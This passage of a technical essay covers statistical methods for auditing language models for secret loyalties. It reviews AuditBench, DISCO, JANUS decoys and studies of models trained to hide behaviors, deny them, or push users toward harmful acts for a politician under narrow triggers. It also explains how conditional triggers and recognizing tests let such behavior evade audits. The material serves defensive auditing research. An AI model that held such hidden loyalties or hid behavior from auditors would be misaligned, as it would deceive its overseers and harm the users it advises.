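Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a test bed for such searches. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit to it. One behavior is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 talks to each model and tries to identify its hidden behavior.

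The investigator keeps a research log and a separate file for each behavior it suspects. Each file should contain quotations from the model and similar prompts that did not trigger the behavior. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator must cut the number of files to ten or fewer. A judge model counts the run as a success if any remaining file matches the hidden behavior. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful extra tool, which gave the model large batches of unfinished text to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

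This scoring makes sense for comparing auditing tools, but it doesn't penalize false alarms, so a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. The instructions also state that the model definitely has a hidden behavior, and encourage the investigator to finish with close to ten guesses if the evidence supports that many. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether it has a hidden behavior, and an investigator with these instructions would probably list suspicions about an untampered model too.

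Some tools made false leads more common. One tool altered the model's internal activations to make it more honest, but the altered model often falsely admitted to misbehavior, which investigators wasted time following up. Sheshadri and colleagues also had a judge model search 11,060 transcripts for behaviors that nobody had planted. Only one of the behaviors it flagged was reproducible. Because of a bug in the training data, some models went on to write the user's next message after finishing their answer. The others appeared in less than 1% of about 17,000 new replies.

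### Tests that nobody counts

Every company that an investigator considers and drops counts as a test. Suppose an investigator has the model choose between a company and a matched rival 20 times, then does the same for 199 more companies, dropping each one that looks ordinary. One company wins 15 of its 20 contests. An unfavored company does at least this well about 2.1% of the time (p ≈ 0.021), so the result would look like decent evidence in a report that mentioned only this company. But across 200 companies, the investigator should expect about four such results even if the model favors none of them.

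In this case the auditor could go through the logs and correct for 200 tests. Usually the number of tests is much less clear. If an investigator reads a few hundred open-ended replies and notices one that praises a certain senator, any other person, company or country in those replies could have stood out in the same way. The investigator has in effect tested all of them without writing any of them down. Trying each suspect in several kinds of scenario and reporting only the most lopsided result multiplies the number of tests again, as does trying several scores.

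A search for revealing scenarios can also find ones that make any model seem loyal. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, manual checks confirmed loyal behavior in 40% of 20 cases for the smallest model trained to be loyal. But a model of the same size without that training gave loyal-looking replies to extreme prompts 70% of the time. An investigator who never tried the prompts on a reference model would have taken such replies as evidence of loyalty.

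The auditor can't apply a Bonferroni correction without knowing the number of tests. As with screening a fixed list, the auditor can solve this by testing the suspects on new replies. The correction then has to cover only the suspects tested on them, however many others the investigator considered earlier.

### How often AI investigators' findings replicate

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call this kind of search "behavior discovery." They define a behavior discovery algorithm as a procedure that sends a model at most a fixed number of queries and returns a list of rejected null hypotheses. Each hypothesis concerns a pattern, such as the model preferring a senator's speeches to those of matched colleagues more than half the time, rather than a single example, such as one reply that flatters the senator. New replies can confirm or contradict a pattern.

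They gave AI agents five tasks, none of which concerned loyalty:

- Find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English.
- Find topics on which a model answers without hedging words.
- Find prompts that make an image model draw cats of a particular color.
- Find activities for which an image model mostly draws right-handed people.
- Find visual patterns that an image model can or can't mirror accurately.

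At first, the agents used no statistical tests. In the simplest method, self-report, the agent asked the model to describe its own behavior. Other methods spread queries over fixed categories or adapted them to earlier replies. One of these, the AuditBench investigator's method, used a running log.

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's behaviors, so Madras and colleagues checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries and calculated a p-value. They used the number of large p-values to estimate how many patterns were false, as Kline and colleagues did for employers. About half of the false patterns should have p-values above 0.5, so if three of ten reported patterns do, about six are probably false. By this estimate, the unaided methods had false discovery rates of roughly 40% to 95%, and rates on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 100%. The AuditBench method was one of the better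 ones, averaging 27% on the text tasks and 53% on the image tasks.

Madras and colleagues also tried counting a pattern as false whenever its new p-value was above 0.05. The two estimates mostly agreed on average, but this simpler rule often rejects mild effects that are real. In the running example, the favored candidate would fail it about 38% of the time with 100 replies. Neither estimate catches every mistake, because the same AI agent that found the patterns also ran the check. If it consistently misjudged some kind of reply, the false pattern would replicate.

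### Testing the findings with e-BH

To reduce the false discoveries, Madras and colleagues let each method explore freely with half of its queries and used the other half to test the patterns it reported. They converted each p-value p into an e-value with the formula κp^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. They then applied the e-BH procedure with a target false discovery rate of 10%.

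This brought the false discovery rates down to 2% or less on average for the text tasks and to between 7% and 19% for the image tasks. Madras and colleagues suspect that the rates above 10% came from hypotheses too vague to test properly. The methods also found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

Part of that loss comes from having only half as many queries for exploring. Converting p-values to e-values also reduces power. If an investigator names ten suspects and only one is favored, e-BH needs an e-value of 10/0.1, or 100, to flag that one alone. With κ = 0.5, that corresponds to a p-value of 0.000025. Madras and colleagues used a refinement called boosting, which relaxes this to about 0.0006, but the Bonferroni threshold for the same ten tests would be 0.01. An auditor looking for one principal is better off with Bonferroni if the suspects and the number of replies are fixed before the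 test begins.

### DISCO

Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, lets an investigator alternate between proposing hypotheses and testing them:

1. Choose a hypothesis, either a new one or one that is still open.
2. Send the model a batch of new queries about it (20 to 50 in the experiments).
3. Calculate a p-value from the batch, convert it to an e-value, and multiply the hypothesis's running e-value by it.
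4. Freeze the hypothesis once its running e-value reaches 50 or it has had three batches. In the experiments, the agents also abandoned a hypothesis if its e-value fell below 0.99.
5. When the queries run out, apply e-BH to all the hypotheses tested, including the abandoned ones.

The last step is the main improvement over ordinary e-BH, which needs an upper limit on the number of hypotheses before the search starts. With 900 queries in batches of 30, that limit would be 30, and a lone discovery would need an e-value of 300 at the 10% level. If the investigator tests only ten hypotheses, the basic form of DISCO lowers the required e-value to about 100.

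Using the actual number of suspects is risky if the investigator can see the e-values. Suppose the model favors nobody, and the first suspect's e-value is equally likely to be 2 or 0. The investigator stops if it is 2 and tests nine more suspects if it is 0. The proof of e-BH requires that the sum of the unfavored suspects' e-values, divided by the number of suspects, average at most 1. This quantity is 2 in the first case and averages 0.9 in the second, so its overall average is 1.45. It exceeds 1 because the investigator keeps the list short only when the first suspect's e-value is high by chance. The proof then guarantees only that the false discovery rate is at most 14.5%, instead of 10%.

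DISCO prevents this by hiding most of the evidence from the selector, the AI agent that chooses the next hypothesis. The selector sees only whether each e-value is below 0.99, between 0.99 and 50, or at least 50, so it can't distinguish an e-value of 2 from one of 30. It never sees the model's replies, its memory is cleared before every round, and a separate agent writes the queries. The number of hypotheses can still depend on which range an e-value is in, but not on its exact value. Simulations estimate the average e-value of false hypotheses in each range, and the guarantee accounts for these averages.

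In the simplest version, with only one range below the freezing limit, the false discovery rate is at most

α × E + K × P

where α is the level used for e-BH, K is the largest possible number of hypotheses, P is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the freezing limit, and E is the highest average e-value, after any number of batches, of false hypotheses that haven't reached it. With α = 5%, κ = 0.5, a freezing limit of 200 and at most 30 hypotheses, E is about 1 and P is 0.00006, so the bound is 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and a limit of 50, false hypotheses reach the limit more often and the bound rises to 12%. In the experiments, Madras and colleagues used a bound calculated after each run, which holds as long as no false hypothesis has reached the limit. The chance of that happening averaged about 3%, so the overall bound is closer to 13% than to the 10% target.

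The guarantee also assumes that the auditor chose the limits and ranges in advance, that the model has no memory of earlier queries, and that the auditor knows the distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis. The last condition is the hardest to meet in a loyalty audit, because the auditor has to estimate ordinary treatment from a reference model or other candidates.

The table shows averages per run. A true discovery here is a pattern that passed the 5% test on new queries.

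| Method | False discovery rate, text | False discovery rate, images | True discoveries, text | True discoveries, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 67% | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| AuditBench method | 27% | 53% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| AuditBench method with e-BH | 2% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Same kind of search as DISCO, upper limit fixed in advance | 1% | 0% | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0% | 1% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
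| Report any e-value above 10 | 1% | 1% | 7.9 | 5.9 |

Hiding the replies from the selector doesn't seem to have hurt. On the text tasks, DISCO found 8.9 true patterns per run when the selector saw only ranges and 5.3 when it saw everything, though the guarantee was less favorable in the second case. On the image tasks, the two versions did about equally well.

The method in the last row did surprisingly well for one that makes no correction for the number of hypotheses, probably because so many of the patterns that the agents proposed were real. When Madras and colleagues simulated a search in which real patterns were rare, the same method exceeded the target false discovery rate, while DISCO stayed below it. A search for one principal is more like the simulation, and it would also need larger batches. In the experiments, each hypothesis got at most 60 to 150 queries, while the running example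 takes 155 replies to test one candidate even at the uncorrected 5% level.

### JANUS and its decoys

Another way to estimate false alarms is to run the same search on data where any finding must be false. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) does this with JANUS, a procedure that looks for the kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong. The auditor first fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, without looking at the errors in the audit data. JANUS compares the model's error rates on questions with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes and no labels across the questions to create decoys, which have no real connection with the errors.

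Suppose six of ten properties and ten of 200 decoys show a gap in error rates above some threshold. Since 5% of the decoys pass, about 0.5 of the ten properties should pass by chance, so the estimated share of false findings is 0.5/6, or about 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then checks the properties that pass on a separate set of questions, where the gap must be in the same direction and at least 10 points.

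Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in a set of linked tables. They had made some questions harder by requiring a longer chain of lookups. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of them related to those longer chains. The model got 65% of the long-chain questions wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2.

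The samples had only 150 and 115 questions, so this is weak evidence about whether the model's errors follow a pattern. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point gap less than 10% of the time. Reaching 80% power required a gap of about 37 points in the MuSiQue setup and about 47 points in the LongBench setup.

The check on separate questions caught a likely false alarm. In an additional analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties showed gaps of at least 10 points, but only one of those gaps was larger than 95% of the decoys' gaps. That gap shrank from 36 points to 5 on the separate questions.

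JANUS doesn't guarantee any particular false discovery rate. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the models' errors so that no real patterns remained, and JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of the LongBench simulations, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same second check. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate to 3.7%. An auditor who can calculate valid p-values should use them. Decoys are more useful when there are no p-values, for example when an AI investigator reads replies and decides whom to suspect.

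### Invented names as decoys in a loyalty audit

An auditor could mix invented companies with real ones and count how often the investigator accuses the invented ones. Suppose the investigator looks at equal numbers of each and accuses 12 real companies and nine invented ones. If it is as likely to accuse an invented company as an unfavored real one, then about nine of the 12 accusations are false. This estimate accounts for suspects the investigator considered and dropped, because the investigator treated the invented companies in the same way. Researchers who identify proteins use a similar method, called target-decoy, which has formal guarantees under its own assumptions.

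The investigator must not know which companies are invented. An AI investigator could guess that a company is invented because it doesn't recognize the name, so the auditor should replace all names with codes before the investigator reads the replies. The codes also prevent the investigator from using what it knows about the companies, such as who owns them.

A more serious problem, however, is that the model being audited sees the actual names. Decoys work only if they are exchangeable with unfavored real candidates, meaning that the model would treat both in statistically the same way. Invented companies lack the reputations that real ones have. Suppose the auditor collects 600 replies per name, and the model's true preferences among ordinary real companies have a standard deviation of 3 points. About one invented company in 1,000 would score more than 6.3 points above 50% by chance. From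 the decoys, the auditor would therefore expect two false alarms among 2,000 real companies, but about 80 ordinary ones would score that high.

Real companies make better decoys than invented names if they match the suspects in fame, country and industry and have no plausible connection to an attacker. One of them might still be the principal, but a single principal among several hundred decoys would barely change the threshold. Invented names work better when every candidate is invented, as in bookxd's experiment.

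The auditor could also create decoys by randomly reassigning names to replies within each scenario, much as JANUS shuffles its labels. This removes the effects of both reputation and loyalty from the decoys, so a popular company would stand out from them even if the model has no loyalty to it. If the auditor has a reference model, shuffling which model gave each reply and leaving the names in place is better. Each company then keeps its reputation in the shuffled data and stands out when the two models treat it differently.

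### Exploring freely and testing at the end

The simplest approach for an auditor without a list of suspects is to search without restrictions and do all the statistics afterward. The investigator can follow hunches, read every reply, examine the model's internal activations or act on a tip from an employee. None of this affects the validity of a final test on new replies. A human investigator would find it hard to follow DISCO's rules, since people can't clear their memories between rounds.

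Before collecting the new replies, the auditor has to write down the suspects, the scenarios, the scoring method and the threshold. The scenarios should also be new. If no suspect passes the threshold and the auditor wants to try again, the next round needs its own share of the error rate, such as 2.5% for the first round and 1.25% for the second.

In the running example, the final test of ten suspects takes 292 replies per suspect, or 2,920 in total, compared with 1.2 million to test all 2,000 candidates. DISCO found more than twice as many true patterns as the AuditBench method with e-BH, which is a good reason to use it when a model has many patterns to find. When there is only one principal, though, the main risk is that the investigator never suspects it. AuditBench's investigator found the hidden behavior 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat. If an investigator names the principal that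 often and the test then has 80% power, the audit succeeds 28% of the time. The chance may be even lower for a loyalty, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that ordinary chat often failed to bring out behaviors that depend on context, including the loyalty to Russia.

Testing a fixed list doesn't rely on anyone's hunches, but it can't catch a principal who isn't on the list. An auditor who can run enough queries should test both the list and suspects proposed during the search. For example, the auditor could use a 4% error rate for the list and 1% for ten suspects. With 80% power for each test, this takes about 612 replies per listed candidate and 387 per suspect, compared with 600 and 292 if the auditor tested only one group at 5%.

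## Favoritism under special conditions, and what a clean result rules out

Suppose an auditor tests all 2,000 candidates, follows up every suspect, and flags nobody. The model may favor nobody on the list, or it may favor someone only in situations that none of the scenarios resembled. For example, it might give even-handed advice about office supplies but protect one company whenever a user drafts an antitrust complaint against that company.

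Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, calls the range of situations that set off a loyalty its activation breadth. This runs from narrow, where the model acts on the loyalty only when it meets a trigger the attacker defined, to broad, where it continually judges from context whether to act. For most loyalties in between, the auditor must find out both whom the model favors and when. With 2,000 candidates and 50 possible conditions, that means 100,000 combinations to test.

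### How many replies a rare condition takes

Let c be the share of the auditor's requests that meet the condition, and let a be the activation rate, the probability that the model acts on its loyalty when the condition is met. Each reply about the principal then shows the loyalty with probability ca. The chance that n independent replies all miss it is

(1 − ca)^n

With an activation rate of 70%, a 95% chance of seeing the loyalty at least once takes this many replies:

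| Share of requests that meet the condition | Replies per candidate | Replies for 2,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 42 | 84,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 427 | 854,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 4,300 | 8.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 43,000 | 86 million |

An auditor who knows the condition that triggers the favoritism needs three replies per candidate, while one who meets it by chance in 1 of every 1,000 requests needs about 4,300. Even if the model always acted on its loyalty under that condition, the second auditor would still need about 3,000.

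These numbers assume a new request for every reply. If the auditor sends each request three times, either all three replies meet the condition or none does. When 1 in 1,000 requests meets the condition, reaching 95% then takes about 3,080 different requests and 9,200 replies, more than twice as many replies as with a new request each time.

Seeing the loyalty once is also enough only if the auditor can recognize it. An auditor would notice a reply urging a user to commit violence on behalf of a senator, but couldn't recognize loyalty from one choice between two equally good bids. Suppose the model always picks its principal when the loyalty activates and picks evenly otherwise. If the condition holds in 1 of 1,000 contests, the principal's overall share is 50.035%. Detecting that by counting wins would take more than 12 million replies for a single candidate, even without correcting for the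 rest of the list.

Testing suspected conditions one at a time takes far fewer replies because the effect is no longer diluted. When the condition holds, the same model picks its principal 85% of the time. Detecting this 35-point effect with 80% power takes about 67 replies per combination, even with a Bonferroni correction for all 100,000 combinations. The total is 6.7 million replies, which is large but feasible for an audit. The audit works only if the right condition is among the 50.

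### An audit of models with a known conditional loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tests whether auditors can find such a condition. Lamerton and Roger built models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters that were loyal to one politician. The models encouraged a user to take extreme and harmful action if the user was already inclined to do so and the action would help the politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. Each model encouraged the user in about 70% of 200 test conversations that met the condition.

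The researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. They used five static methods, meaning prompts written in advance. These included asking the model directly about its loyalty, starting its answer for it, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each method had ten prompts, each sampled three times, giving 30 replies for every combination of model, method and level. The researchers also ran 20 audits of each model at each level with Petri, an AI agent that makes up scenarios and holds whole conversations with the model.

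| What the auditor knew | Loyalty detected by static methods | Petri audits |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No loyal behavior |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No loyal behavior |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% | No loyal behavior |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0–17%, depending on model and method | Scores close to those of untampered models |
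| Both | 0–33% | Loyal behavior in 40–50% of audits |

The researchers hand-checked every static reply that an AI judge had flagged and found that about a third of the flags were wrong. At the first three levels, the static methods produced no confirmed detections in 1,350 replies. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the same methods produced 21 in 450.

With both facts known, the researchers checked whether the loyalty was specific to that politician by swapping in four others. The static methods detected loyal behavior in 18% of 50 replies for the real principal and in 4% to 8% for the alternatives. This suggests the loyalty was specific, but the samples were small. If the model treated the principal and the closest alternative alike, chance would produce a gap of 9 replies to 4, or larger, about 12% of the time. In a separate, more convincing test, none of the three models acted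 loyally more than once in 100 conversations about other politicians.

A less selective version of the 7-billion-parameter model acted loyally in 19 of 100 such conversations, though Lamerton and Roger think the true figure is closer to 13 because their judge flagged too much. The loyalty had spread mostly to politicians who resembled the principal. The most affected one got loyal treatment in 9 of 17 conversations, and another got none in 11. This is a problem for swap tests, which rely on similar rivals. This version of the model helped its principal 77% of the time, so an auditor who compared the principal with the most affected politician would see a gap of about 24 points. Including some less similar rivals guards against this, but their reputations differ more from the principal's.

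The smallest untampered model often gave loyal-looking replies to extreme prompts. An auditor who asks about only one politician can mistake weak safety training for loyalty.

### Too few replies, or the wrong scenarios?

Thirty replies is a small sample. If a model reveals its loyalty in each reply with probability r, the chance that it reveals nothing in 30 independent replies is (1 − r)^30, which falls to 5% when r is 9.5%. Finding nothing in 30 replies therefore rules out only rates above 9.5%, at 95% confidence. But the 30 replies came from only ten prompts. If the three replies to each prompt always agree, the auditor has ten independent observations, and finding nothing rules out only rates above about 26%.

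Lamerton and Roger list their small samples as a limitation. Larger samples would have helped with the swaps between politicians, and with the methods that worked a few percent of the time once the auditor knew the name. For example, a method that succeeds in 3.3% of replies has about a 37% chance of producing no successes in 30 replies.

I don't think sample size explains the zeros at the first three levels, however.

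If even one of the ten prompts had met the condition, a model that activates 70% of the time would have had a 97% chance of showing its loyalty in at least one of three replies. Probably none of the prompts met it. Most of them asked about a loyalty, so they sounded like a curious auditor rather than an extremist who wants to help a particular politician. Sending the same ten prompts 1,000 times each would probably still have revealed no loyalty.

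At the third level, the auditor knew the condition and still found nothing. The condition required the user's plan to help the principal, so a conversation could meet it only by naming the right politician. An auditor with a list of politicians could have tried every name. If conversations written by an auditor activate the loyalty 40% of the time, as Petri's did for two of the models when it had both facts, six conversations per name give a 95% chance of seeing it. Testing 2,000 candidates would take 12,000 conversations, plus as many with an untampered model for comparison.

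An auditor who knows both facts can still miss the loyalty. In three other versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, the loyalty activated in 56% to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations. Petri audited each version 20 times with both facts known, and the loyalty never activated in two of them and activated three times in the third. At the researchers' activation rates, 20 misses in a row would be almost impossible if Petri's conversations had met the condition. The condition that triggers a loyalty can evidently be narrower than the auditor's description of it.

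Lamerton and Roger propose testing combinations of principals and conditions, but warn that testing them all would cost too much. At 20 Petri audits per combination, 100,000 combinations would take two million conversations. They suggest starting with the most plausible threats and merging conditions that mean nearly the same thing. An auditor with a fixed budget should follow that advice and generally add more kinds of scenario before collecting more replies to each.

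### A condition nobody planted

The setting a model runs in can also hide a change in its behavior. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether each version would turn down chances to expand its own resources or access. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and an operator can switch this reasoning off.

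A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change caused by harmful training advice. With reasoning on, a version whose training advice was three-quarters harmful differed by about 1 percentage point from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it turned down such chances 30 points less often.

This was a side effect of training, not a loyalty, and it was found in one small model. But many businesses shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so an auditor who tests only the default setting could miss favoritism that those businesses' customers would encounter. Testing both settings doubles the number of replies, but it is much less work than searching for an unknown trigger.

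### What a clean result can claim

"We found no significant favoritism" is not very informative without the number of contests. If a candidate wins 11 of 20 contests, the result isn't significant, but the candidate's true win rate could still be 70%. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) advises researchers to report a null result and the smallest effect they could have detected in the same sentence.

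An auditor could instead report, "In contract decisions of this kind, with reasoning on, the model favors no company on this list by more than 10 points, at 95% confidence." Readers can then see which candidates, situations and effects the audit covered.

To support such a claim, the auditor can use an equivalence test. An ordinary test assumes there is no effect and looks for evidence against that assumption. An equivalence test assumes the effect is at least as large as some bound, and the auditor needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. Having few replies therefore makes a clean result less likely, whereas in an ordinary test it makes one more likely.

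Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used equivalence tests to check whether inference optimizations made a model's answers worse. An AI judge rated answers on a seven-point scale. Before the experiment, Kaplan decided that differences under 0.3 points were too small to matter. An optimized version counted as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the original lay entirely between −0.3 and +0.3. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each bound. A version with 4-bit weights passed, but versions with 3-bit weights did not.

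An auditor looking for favoritism needs only the upper end of each confidence interval. With 600 independent replies, the standard error is about 2 points, so the upper 95% limit for one company tested alone is 1.645 standard errors, or 3.4 points, above its measured share. With 2,000 such limits, about 100 would fall below the true share by chance. For all of them to hold at once with 95% confidence, the auditor can use the Bonferroni value of 4.056 standard errors, which puts each limit about 8.3 points above the estimate. A company that wins 52% of its contests then has an upper limit of 60.3%. Readers can look up any company without invalidating the 95% guarantee.

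A single claim about the whole list needs a smaller margin. An auditor might want to claim that no candidate's effect exceeds 10 points. If the model favors someone by more than that, the auditor would make this false claim only if that candidate's upper limit fell below 10 points, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other 1,999 tests can't make this mistake more likely. The auditor can therefore take the highest score and add only 3.4 points. With 600 replies each, the highest of 2,000 unfavored candidates typically scores about 57%, so the audit would support a limit of roughly 10 points.

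The table shows how many replies give an 80% chance of supporting a chosen bound if the model favors nobody:

| Claim: no candidate favored by more than | Replies per candidate | Replies in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 710 | 1.4 million |
| 5 points | 2,850 | 5.7 million |
| 2 points | 17,800 | 36 million |
| 1 point | 71,200 | 142 million |

The auditor should choose the bound before seeing the results, because afterward it is tempting to decide that whatever the audit could rule out is also what matters. Kaplan's study of drift didn't fix its bounds in advance. It reports how large a change could still exist despite each null result, and leaves the reader to decide whether that is small enough.

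Ordinary preferences make these claims harder to support. With the 3-point spread used earlier, the best-liked innocent candidate will be about 10 points above 50%, and collecting more replies won't bring its upper limit below that. The auditor then has to base the claim on the difference from a reference model, which doubles the variance if both models give equally many replies. Dropping unpromising candidates early also weakens the claim, because a candidate dropped after 113 replies has a simultaneous upper limit at least 19 points above its estimate.

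A limit on the average also does not rule out conditional loyalty. An average effect of 10 points could come from a model that picks its principal every time in one-fifth of the scenarios and is even-handed in the rest. The auditor can set a separate limit for each kind of scenario, but with ten kinds and the same total number of replies, each limit is more than three times as far from its estimate as the overall limit is.

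### Testing the audit on planted loyalties

The power calculations so far assume that the scenarios bring out the loyalty and that the scoring picks it up. The only way to check this is to run the audit on models with known loyalties. Without that check, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, a null result could mean either that the effect doesn't exist or that the method can't detect it.

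Kaplan's two papers show how to do such checks well. In the drift study, every version of a model answered every question twice, so any difference between its two sets of answers was noise. On the questions about self-interest, 2 of 40 such comparisons were significant at the 5% level, the number expected by chance. The versions trained on harmful advice served as positive controls, cases where the researcher knows there is something to find. With reasoning off, the measured change grew from about 5 points when a quarter of the advice was harmful to 43 points when all of it was.

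In the earlier study, Kaplan included a null test of the software, a way of speeding up the model that provably leaves the distribution of its answers unchanged apart from tiny rounding errors. Any measured loss of quality would therefore point to a mistake in the experiment, and the test exposed two bugs during development. Null tests can also reveal subtler problems. In the drift study, the same unmodified model gave results up to about 3 points apart on different servers, so an auditor should run the suspect and reference models on the same server if possible.

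For a loyalty audit, a colleague could plant loyalties in copies of the model, each to a different principal, and mix in some untampered copies. The auditor would run the full audit on every copy without knowing which was which. The share of planted principals that the auditor flags estimates the audit's real power, and flags on untampered copies reveal its false alarms. Some loyalties should be conditional, and the colleague should not tell the auditor the conditions. Inventing companies to serve as principals, as bookxd did, would remove the effects of reputation but make the test less realistic.

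Suppose the formulas predict 80% power, but the auditor finds only 8 of 20 planted principals. Bad luck is very unlikely to explain this, so the scenarios or the scoring must be missing something. If the auditor finds 16 of 20, the real power could still be as low as 60%, because 20 is a small sample.

The result also depends on how the colleague planted the loyalties. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviors by different training methods and tested an AI investigator on the resulting models. When the models had learned a behavior from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing, the investigator succeeded in 51% of runs, averaged over its tools. When they had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, it succeeded in 22%. The best tool reached 87% on the first group, but on the second no tool beat ordinary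 chat by more than about 2 percentage points. An auditor who practiced only on the easier models would badly overestimate the chance of catching a real attacker.

Even the harder models may be too easy a test. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training changes a small, recognizable part of a model, and that a behavior that developed more diffusely might be harder to find. The measured power is therefore best read as an estimate for attackers who work like the colleague, though it is still much better evidence than a formula alone. Planting loyalties also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor would need the developer's help.

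### Limits that more replies can't remove

The most obvious limit is that the principal may not be on the list, especially if it is a company that benefits from everyday commercial advice. Favoritism toward an unlisted principal might still show up through a listed subsidiary or ally, but an auditor can't rely on this.

Other defenses don't need a list. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee suggests giving the same work to models from several companies and having them check one another, since one attacker is unlikely to have tampered with all of them. This protection would weaken if one company pulled far ahead of its rivals, which Banerjee considers more likely than not. Banerjee also expects attackers to plant the loyalty using the company's own AI research systems, so the company could monitor what its staff ask those systems to do. Lamerton and Roger had some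 success screening training data with an AI monitor, which gave its highest concern rating to only a few samples. The researchers had planted between a third and 71% of those. A more careful attacker could make the planted data look innocent.

Favoritism is harder to detect in a model that recognizes tests. If the model favors its principal only when it believes a request is real, then c in the formula includes the share of test requests it believes are real. If it believes none of them are, c is zero, and no number of replies will reveal the favoritism. Swap tests have one advantage here, because a model without memory sees only one version of each request and can't notice that the auditor changed the name. But two suspiciously equal bids may still look artificial.

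In the drift study, Kaplan checked whether the models were adjusting their behavior because the questions looked like tests. Two AI judges rated the questions about 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled tests. The models drifted just as much on the self-interest questions that looked most like tests as on the others, which suggests that they weren't adjusting. Those models had no reason to hide anything, though, and Kaplan says the finding doesn't extend to a model that conceals a change on purpose.

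The best available reply is to build scenarios from real requests, chosen unpredictably, with only the names changed. An auditor with access to a model's internal activations can also check whether those have changed. In Kaplan's study, these readings shifted steadily with the share of harmful advice in the training data, even when the model's answers did not. But training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as adding harmful advice shifted it further, so the readings mean little without comparison to a model trained on harmless data.

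Finally, effects too small to detect can add up. If a model advises on 100 million contracts and favors a company by 1 percentage point, that company wins a million more of them than it should. Detecting a 1-point effect anywhere on the list would take 60,000 replies per candidate, or 120 million in total. Similarly, a loyalty that shows in 7 of 10,000 relevant conversations has about a 66% chance of not appearing in 600 test replies, but would appear about 700 times in a million relevant conversations with real users.

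*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer for rare behaviors. The researchers estimated each test request's probability of producing a harmful reply, even when the request produced none in the test. Most requests had tiny probabilities, but a few had much larger ones. The researchers measured how quickly the probabilities rose across the ten highest and extended that trend to a much larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

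The method assumes that test requests resemble real ones. If a loyalty depends on a condition that none of the 900 requests comes close to meeting, the trend will not reveal it. The method also works better for rare, recognizable behaviors, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, than for a slight bias in every decision.

A slight tilt becomes harmful when it is repeated over many uses, but those uses can also provide enough data to measure it. A company that handles millions of requests could rerun a random sample of them with the names swapped, keep doing so for as long as the model is in use, and pool the results. Small effects would gradually become detectable, and the test scenarios would be realistic because they come from real requests. The company would have to protect its users' privacy, and outsiders would have to trust it to report what it found, including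 any favoritism toward itself.
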